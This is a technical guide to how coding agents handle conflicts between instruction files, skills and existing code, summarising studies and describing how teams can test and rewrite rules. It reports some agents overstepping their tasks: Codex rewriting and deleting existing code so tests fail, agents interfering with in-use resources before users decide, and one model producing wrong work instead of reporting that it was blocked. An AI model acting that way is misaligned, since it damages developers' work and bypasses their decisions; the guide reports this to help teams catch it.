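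Location can't resolve a conflict between two rules in the same file. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes such a case in a C# project. One rule required every `IDisposable` object, which typically holds a resource such as a network connection, to use a declaration that releases it automatically. Another prohibited callers from releasing an `HttpClient` that came from a shared factory. The rules conflicted only for those clients. After a code review exposed the problem, the developers checked how the framework behaves and added a limit to the first rule. An agent could have reached the same result by following the specific rule over the general one.

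If neither rule is more specific, the agent can run `git blame` to see when someone added each line. Developers often add a rule without deleting the one it replaces, so the newer line is the better guess. In Claude Code, a developer can also run `/doctor prompt-audit`, which looks for instruction files that contradict each other and proposes edits.

Chance affects conflicts between skills too. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested pairs of skills, A and B, installed together. In 79 combinations of a pair and a model, agents opened a different skill first when the researchers changed the order of the list and added one character to the front of B. Runs that opened B first fulfilled 9.4 percentage points fewer of the core functions that only A called for. In 97% of runs, the agent opened its first skill before it changed anything, so it has time to read and compare every skill that matches the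 task before it starts work.

### Which instructions models follow in a direct conflict

Models may not follow the order of precedence that a vendor describes. *Harness-IF* includes a separate pilot from April 2026 that tested direct conflicts. The pilot used four pairs of contradictory style rules and put the rules in each pair in different places, such as the project file and a skill description. Half the runs swapped the two rules, so that a model's preference for one style would not favour either place. Nine model versions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed 916 runs. Programs scored the runs, and 889 had a clear outcome.

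System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for first place, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength β. The probability that a model follows the rule in place i over the one in place j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user instructions, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. These give the following estimates for a rule in the project file.

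| Place of the contradictory rule | Models follow the project file |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | 51% |
| System prompt | 52% |
| Tool description | 76% |
| Skill description | 87% |

A developer therefore can't count on a request overriding AGENTS.md, even though both Codex passages give the request precedence. Naming the rule probably helps, as in "skip the tests this time, although AGENTS.md requires them", but the pilot did not test this.

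The user's instruction came last in the prompt but only tied, so coming last isn't enough to win a conflict. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's explanation for nested files, although the pilot didn't compare two AGENTS.md files. Despite the low precedence of skill descriptions, models followed 78.6% of the rules placed there in the main benchmark.

The pilot is a weak guide to any one model. It used only four conflicts, all about style, and only six of the nine model versions individually showed the same order. All nine are older than the models most developers now use. System prompts did better in Ding and colleagues' tests of contradictory instructions, where models usually followed the system prompt over the project's instruction file.

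### When the code contradicts a rule

Instruction files can go out of date as the code changes. Xu and Wu found that an AGENTS.md in Codex's own repository still required agents to update a document that had been deleted 24 days earlier. That mistake is easy to spot, but an agent has a harder choice when the file requires `print` and every module uses logging.

To test this choice, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a feature request that didn't mention conventions. Building the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging, where the file required one and the code consistently used the other. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the file required one convention in some projects and the other convention in the rest, so a model's bias toward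 one convention could not explain the results.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra one-sentence instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

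Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that follow the code | Runs that report the conflict | Runs that rewrite old code | Runs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 100% |
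| Codex | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 78.8% |
| Codex | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 100% |

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. It was more careful where a mistake could do real damage, and followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests failed after 17 of those 20 rewrites.

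Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because the study never delivered the code as an instruction or the file as tool output. The agents may also have assumed that the team wanted to change its code, in which case following the file would have been reasonable.

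Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had already found the same preference for written rules. In all 39 trials where a written standard contradicted working code, agents followed the standard on every disputed point, even when it required a worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In a further comparison covering 3,385 decisions, agents chose the better practice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with only the code to go by, and never with an outdated standard. Deleting an outdated standard therefore improves agents' choices, but correcting it improves them far more.

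### Outdated descriptions and unfinished migrations

Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent from descriptions of the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so an agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which the agent can check against the code. The distinction works for these two sentences because nothing in the code could make the first one false.

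It helps less with a line like "Report warnings and status messages with print()", which comes from one of the test projects. Xu and Wu regard such a line as a description phrased as a command. That is correct in their projects, where the file is deliberately outdated. In a real repository, the same words could record a recent decision that the code doesn't yet follow.

In Task C, for example, an agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions could conclude that R3 and the old module disagree, follow the module, and write its new warning with `print`. The word "new" might prevent this, but many teams leave it out.

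Rules like this are common enough to matter. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects against their code. They estimated that only 2.2% of the 41,090 mentions of files and folders were wrong. But of the 184 checkable rules they found about which parts of a program may import which other parts or libraries, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file.

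Several of these rules describe a migration. One project prohibited imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 when the study ended. An agent that followed the code there would add imports that the team is trying to remove. Nothing in other rules suggested that they were goals. One project prohibited a standard Go package in its business code, which had 107 imports of it at both the start and the end.

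These results show that a rule can be current even if the code breaks it in a hundred places. They don't show that most rules that the code contradicts are goals, because the study covered only one kind of rule and followed the median file for 67 days, which left little time for rules to go out of date. Ghimire and Damian recommend that developers mark goals as goals and state the current exceptions and the direction of change.

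Where developers haven't done that, the project's history often shows which source is current. If the team changed the code after someone wrote the line, the line is probably outdated. If the line is newer than the code that contradicts it, it is more likely to be a goal, especially if recent files comply with it.

| Line in the instruction file | What the agent finds | Probable meaning | New code |
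|---|---|---|---|
| "Report status messages with print()" | The team converted every module to logging a year after adding the line | Outdated description | Use logging |
| "In new code use logging, not print" (R3) | Old modules use `print`, recent ones use logging | Goal | Use logging |
| "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it" | The number of imports is falling | Goal | Don't import MUI |
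| "Store amounts as floating-point numbers" | All code uses whole cents, and the history explains nothing | Unclear | Use cents and report the conflict |

In the last row, following the existing code is safer because other functions expect cents, and mixing the two conventions could produce wrong totals. The agent should not convert existing code as part of an unrelated task in any of the four cases.

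Xu and Wu's sentence is still worth adding for a developer whose instruction files are mostly neglected. It would be safer with an exception for rules about new code and migrations, though nobody seems to have tested that version.

### Choosing, asking and reporting

Agents often report a conflict but act before the user can settle it. *ClashBench* (2026) tested conflicts over resources, where an agent's task needs something that is already in use. In the runs where agents reported the conflict, they interfered with the existing use before the user had decided 65.6% of the time, and stopped to leave the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time. These percentages might not apply to conflicts between rules, which may seem less serious to an agent.

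Whether an agent stops also depends on the model. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld facts that a task required, Opus reported being blocked in all eight trials, Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex in none of eight. GPT-5 produced wrong work instead. A team therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will ask whenever it has reason to.

When an agent suspects a conflict, it should take these steps before it edits anything that the conflict affects:

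1. Check that both instructions apply to this change, and look for a way to satisfy both.
2. If the request explicitly contradicts a rule, follow the request for this task. If the rule protects other people, data or security, confirm first that the developer knows about it and may waive it.
3. If two rules conflict, prefer the one whose file is closest to the edited file, then the more specific one, then the newer one.
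4. If a rule conflicts with the code, use the history to decide whether the rule is outdated or a goal.
5. If the choice is still unclear, ask when a wrong guess would cost more than the wait. Otherwise, take the option that is easier to undo.

Asking is most useful when the choice is hard to reverse, such as a change to stored data or to an interface other companies use. A useful question identifies both instructions, explains the result of following each, and recommends one. If the agent only asks, "AGENTS.md and the code disagree about amounts. What should I do?", the developer has to repeat the agent's research.

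If nobody is there to answer, the agent should finish everything that the conflict doesn't affect. It can then take the reversible option and commit it separately so a developer can undo it without losing the other work. If every option could do lasting harm, as converting a database might, the agent should leave that part undone.

The final message should report the conflict even when the choice was easy, because the next session will run into it again. Suppose an agent works overnight on a report of monthly refunds and finds the contradictory line about amounts. It could write, "AGENTS.md requires floating-point amounts, but the existing code and its tests use whole cents. I used cents in the new report and changed no existing code. If cents are right, AGENTS.md needs correcting. If you are moving to floating-point amounts, only `refund_total` needs to change in the new report."

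## Testing how an agent reads a rule, and rewriting the rule

Suppose the team behind the example repository adds a sixth rule to its AGENTS.md:

- **R6:** For API changes, update the docs.

A week later, an agent rewrites a page of the manual after renaming a function that no customer can see. The team can't tell from one mistake whether the wording of R6 is at fault, because agents vary from run to run and this one might have rewritten the page even without R6. To find out, the team can run the agent on tasks where the team already knows whether R6 applies.

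### A paired test

1. **Write down what the rule should mean.** The team agrees that R6 applies when a change alters what a public endpoint accepts or returns.
2. **Choose tasks in pairs.** For each task that meets the condition, find near neighbours that don't.
3. **Run every task with the rule and without it.** Start each run from the same commit in a fresh session, and repeat it several times.
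4. **Inspect what the agent did.** Look at the changed files and the commands, and record whether the agent updated the docs.

| Task that meets the condition | Near neighbour that does not |
|---|---|
| Rename a field in the list of orders | Rename a variable in the code that builds the list |
| Add an endpoint for refunds | Move the existing order code to another file |
| Change the default number of orders per page | Speed up the database query behind the page |

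A typo fix would be too easy a neighbour, because hardly any agent would mistake it for an API change. The Agent Skills documentation similarly advises testing when a skill loads with near-misses, such as requests that share keywords with the skill, which it calls "the most valuable negative test cases". The requests for R6 shouldn't mention documentation, or the agent may update it for that reason alone.

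For the runs without the rule, the team deletes only that line from the file. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes two other precautions in its tool for testing skills. Each run gets a clean context, so nothing carries over from the previous one, and the agents that compare two versions don't know which is which. A person who scores the runs shouldn't know which version they are scoring either.

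### What the numbers mean

Suppose the team picks five tasks that meet the condition and four neighbours for each. It runs all 25 tasks four times with R6 and four times without it, for a total of 200 runs.

| | Condition met (20 runs) | Condition not met (80 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent updates the docs with R6 | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agent updates the docs without R6 | 4 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Difference | 60 points | 5 points |

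With R6, the agent had 80% compliance and 10% over-application. It updated the docs in 24 runs, and 16 of those updates (67%) were warranted. Even at 10% over-application, it made twice as many unneeded updates as omissions, because the condition was false in most runs.

The warranted share depends on how often the condition holds in real work. If π is the share of tasks that meet it, c the compliance rate and o the over-application rate, the warranted share is

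πc / (πc + (1 − π)o)

In the test, 20% of tasks change the public interface (π = 20%). If only 5% of the team's real tasks do, the share of updates that are warranted falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, even though the agent reads the rule as well as before.

Without R6, the agent still updated the docs in 20% of the relevant runs, so the rule accounts for 60 percentage points of the 80% compliance rate. It increases over-application by only 5 points.

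Those 5 points could be chance. If all runs were independent, a 95% interval would be roughly 35 to 85 points for the added compliance and −3 to 13 points for the added over-application. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of one task tend to go the same way. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) simulated a similar comparison and estimated that detecting a 10-point difference in pass rates 80% of the time would take about 120–200 tasks. In those simulations, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%, although Khatri concludes that extra repeats barely help. Few teams will run 120 tasks for one rule, but a small test can still reveal large problems, and the failed runs often show what went wrong.

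### Scores that hide over-application

*Harness-IF* leaves out "not applicable" verdicts, and a benchmark that does this can't detect the eight unneeded updates. Counting inapplicable runs as compliant also hides them and raises the score.

| How the team scores the runs | Agent in the test | Agent that updates the docs in all 80 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out inapplicable runs | 80% | 80% |
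| Count inapplicable runs as compliant | 96% | 96% |
| Report both groups | 80% compliance, 10% over-application | 80% compliance, 100% over-application |

Automated checks can easily report compliance with an instruction that didn't apply. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories, along with the instruction files in force at the time. They had a model write a script to check each suitable instruction. Of the 4,123 scripts they accepted, 62.3% reported compliance for a commit that touched no relevant files. They therefore ran each script only on commits that touched the right types of file.

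Of the 2,053 instructions with at least one relevant commit, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. Many of these results rest on very few commits, but the split remained among instructions with five or more. The average for an instruction file is therefore a poor guide to any one rule, so a team should test its important rules separately.

The scripts were also unreliable. Voria and colleagues checked 94 of them by hand and found that 67 correctly implemented the instruction. Most commonly, the model that wrote the scripts treated an example in the instruction file as a literal requirement.

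Some rules can't be checked from the changed files alone. As Voria and colleagues point out, following "run the linter" leaves no trace in the files, so the team needs the log of commands. For R3, the team needs to check only the added lines, because checking the whole file would also find the old `print` calls.

### Why task success is a poor measure

Studies of whether instruction files help usually measure whether the agent solves the task or how much the work costs. Neither measure shows how well the agent interpreted a rule.

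Khatri tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on real changes from three Python projects. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, each three times under each of three conditions: no instruction file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of topic files that the agent could open as needed. A run passed if the code passed the tests that the developers had written for the original change, which the agent never saw. Khatri scored 288 runs.

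| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was so small that it would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri looked at runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked skill, not information about the repository. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead.

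The instruction file may still have changed how Claude Code worked. One project's AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the topic files. This result is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of tasks that Khatri examined after the main analysis. But even a large change wouldn't show up in the pass rate, because the number of test runs doesn't affect whether the final code works. The pass rate also can't show whether an agent follows R6, because the agent could pass the same tests either way.

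Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured time and tokens instead. They took 124 merged changes of at most 100 lines each, from ten repositories, and had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate them with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440. The researchers checked in 50 tasks that the agent had made real changes, but did not test whether the code was correct.

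An agent may finish faster because it found the right files sooner or because it skipped a step that the instruction file requires. Following a rule can also add work, as the testing instructions did in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. Instruction files raised costs in that study, but the files and tasks were different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

An instruction file can improve task success when it supplies facts that the agent can't find elsewhere. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) cites another result from Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that model-written instruction files improved performance by 2.7% on average when they removed all other documentation from the repositories. This result doesn't show whether agents applied conditional rules in the right situations.

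### Testing the check itself

A team that often repeats the test will want a program to score the runs, and will then need to check that the program scores them correctly. *TellOnce*, the system that turns users' corrections into rules, has a good procedure for this.

The system stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, along with the user's words that support it. For example, it stores a rule for the project if the user says "in this project, do not add new dependencies", but no lasting rule if the user says "for this refactor only, add no dependencies". It keeps later exceptions attached to the rules they modify.

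Before the system uses a check, a model writes three to nine test cases. They must include cases that comply with the rule, cases that violate it, and at least one to which it doesn't apply. A second model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every case.

In one example, a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed. An edit passes if it rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if it removes the reason but leaves the workaround in place. An edit that doesn't affect such a comment is "not applicable". If the checker doesn't have access to the old comment, the result is "unknown", which does not count as compliance.

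In a test with 31 clearly specified rules, the system correctly declined to write checks for 19 that it couldn't judge from the available evidence. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its cases.

A separate experiment suggests that such checks help agents comply. It used 29 preferences drawn from one developer's past corrections and averaged the results over six models. Compliance was 31.6% without rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. It rose to 70.1% when the rules had explicit scopes and criteria and a checker applied them during the work. The last condition changed both the rules' format and the checking, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

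The procedure also needs to catch cases where the agent applies a rule whose condition isn't met. In TellOnce, "not applicable" leads to no action, whatever the agent did. A check for R6 should also have a test case in which the agent updates the docs after renaming an internal function, and the check should report that update as unneeded.

### Matching the repair to the failure

| What the failed runs have in common | Repair to try |
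|---|---|
| The agent acts on one kind of near neighbour, or misses one kind of relevant task | State the condition more exactly |
| The agent applies the rule in unrelated parts of the repository | Narrow the path |
| The agent acts in a special case that the team wants to exclude | Name the exception |
| The agent follows the words but misses the purpose | Add the reason |
| The agent skips steps in a long procedure | Move the procedure to a skill |
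| The agent sometimes omits a step that it must never miss | Use a hook |

Stating the condition usually means replacing a general word with something the agent can look up. Kearns gives the example "Don't edit generated code", which leaves the agent to work out which code is generated. The improved version names the folder, the schema to edit instead and the command to run afterwards. Kearns also replaces "Run the tests" with instructions that depend on the change, and requires the full suite only for changes to shared code.

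How a rule expresses its condition may matter too. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks and worded it in four ways. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. The table shows how often agents marked every such function.

| Wording | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b |
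|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth combination, Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code, almost never followed any version.

Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing, but the direct version they tested also had a condition. It called for the comment in "every Python function you add or modify". A team can keep the condition in R1 the same way, by writing "Run `make gen` after every change to `api/schema/`". The researchers left out sessions in which the agent changed no Python function, so they couldn't see whether "if" keeps an agent from following a rule where it doesn't apply. They also tested only one sentence per style, and in Harness-IF, rules with explicit conditions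 did slightly better than plain commands. Putting the command first is therefore worth trying, but a team shouldn't delete a condition to do so.

Adding a reason to the rule made no difference for Opus 5, hurt Sonnet 5 and helped gpt-oss-120b. The marker rule needed no interpretation, so the experiment couldn't show whether a reason helps in borderline cases. A reason may not help when the agent forgets the rule, but it is more promising when the agent remembers the rule and misreads it.

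### Configuration smells

A "code smell" is a pattern that often points to a deeper problem. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to instruction files. They collected six smells from 14 articles of practical advice, then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular repositories. A language model searched for four of the smells, and one of the researchers reviewed its findings.

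| Smell | What it means | Files | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Automatic tools already check the rule | 58 | Leave it to the tool |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 | Shorten it |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks load every time | 29 | Move them to a skill |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since creating it | 24 | Review it |
| Conflicting instructions | Two rules contradict each other | 16 | Keep one |
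| Blind reference | A link has no explanation of its purpose | 14 | Explain when to read it |

The paper's headline figure for lint leakage is 62%, but that figure includes four false alarms. The table leaves out false alarms for all four smells that the model searched for.

Some smells are likely to cause misreadings. In the component library Inkline, one instruction puts new components in `packages/ui/components` and another puts them in `packages/components`, so an agent can't follow both. The file for Quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, includes steps for adding a new operating system, which load in every session though few tasks need them. Moving the steps to a skill would keep them out of the other sessions, but the skill's description would then be the condition for loading them. Anthropic warns that a skill loads when it shouldn't if its description is too broad, and never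 loads if the description is too narrow.

The researchers took the smells from published advice and did not test whether they make agents perform worse. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested two of them in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The sessions used a marker rule like the one Tsuchida and colleagues later adopted. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule within the file, spread instructions over several files, and added a contradictory instruction in another file. None of these changes detectably affected compliance, and the evidence of no effect was strongest for length and contradiction.

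The task mattered more, with compliance differing by 26 percentage points between two tasks. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session. These results don't show that long files are harmless, because an agent may follow a rule about a simple marker despite clutter that would make it miss a more complicated rule. But they suggest that when an agent omits a rule late in a session, adding a check at the end is more promising than shortening the file.

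### Moving mandatory steps to hooks

*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, explains why hooks are more dependable than prompts. The harness runs a hook at a fixed point, so running the hook doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A hook can format code after every edit or block an action. If it blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message and can try again.

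R1 is well suited to a hook that runs before each commit. When the commit changes anything in `api/schema/`, the hook runs `make gen` and blocks the commit if the result differs from what the agent was about to commit. R2 is harder to enforce, because a program can easily confirm that a test exists but not that it tests anything useful.

Hooks need testing too. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that in its Claude Code set-up, subagents (helper agents started by a main agent) never consulted the hooks in the directory where they worked. A team that uses subagents should include them in its test and repeat essential checks on the server that every change has to pass through. The team should also test harmless actions that closely resemble the ones a hook is meant to block, since a hook can block these too if its condition is too broad.

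### Rewriting R6 in stages

Suppose the team looks at the failed runs from its test of R6. All four omissions came from the task that changed the default number of orders per page, which the agent apparently didn't regard as an API change. Four of the unneeded updates came from the task that renamed an internal function. The other four came from the task that changed an endpoint used only by the company's own monitoring, and the agent also made those updates when R6 was absent. In three of the 16 runs where an update was warranted, the agent also rewrote the README.

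The team makes one change at a time:

| Repair | Wording after the change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| None | "For API changes, update the docs." | |
| State the condition | "Update the docs with every change to what an endpoint accepts or returns, including default values." | The missed default and the internal function |
| Narrow the coverage | "Update **the endpoint's page in `docs/api/`** with every change to what **it** accepts or returns, including default values." | The README edits |
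| Name the exception | Add "Endpoints under `/internal/` have no pages." | The monitoring endpoint |
| Add the reason | Add "Customers write their programs from these pages." | Borderline cases, such as a new error message |

The exception has to be explicit because the agent documented the monitoring endpoint even without R6. A clearer condition might stop the rule from making this more likely, but the agent would still have no instruction against it.

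The team decides against loading R6 only when the agent handles files in `api/`. The default number of orders per page is set in `config/`, so the rule might not load for the task in which the agent missed it. The rule would also still load for the internal function, which is in `api/`.

Writing a page takes several steps, such as adding a sample request and rebuilding the manual. The team moves those to a skill called `api-docs`. It also adds a hook that blocks a commit if a public endpoint has no page. The hook can't tell whether an existing page is accurate, so the rule stays in the file:

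```markdown
Update the endpoint's page in `docs/api/` with every change to what it
accepts or returns, including default values. Endpoints under `/internal/`
have no pages. Customers write their programs from these pages. For the
page format and build steps, use the `api-docs` skill.
```

After each change to the rule, the team reruns the 25 tasks and undoes the change if it causes more harm than it prevents. The team also needs to test the final version on new tasks, because it wrote that version to fix failures in the old ones. One new task might be to change the default sort order, and a similar one might be to change the format of an internal log. If developers on the team use different agents, the team needs to test each agent separately, since wording that improves one model's results can worsen another's.
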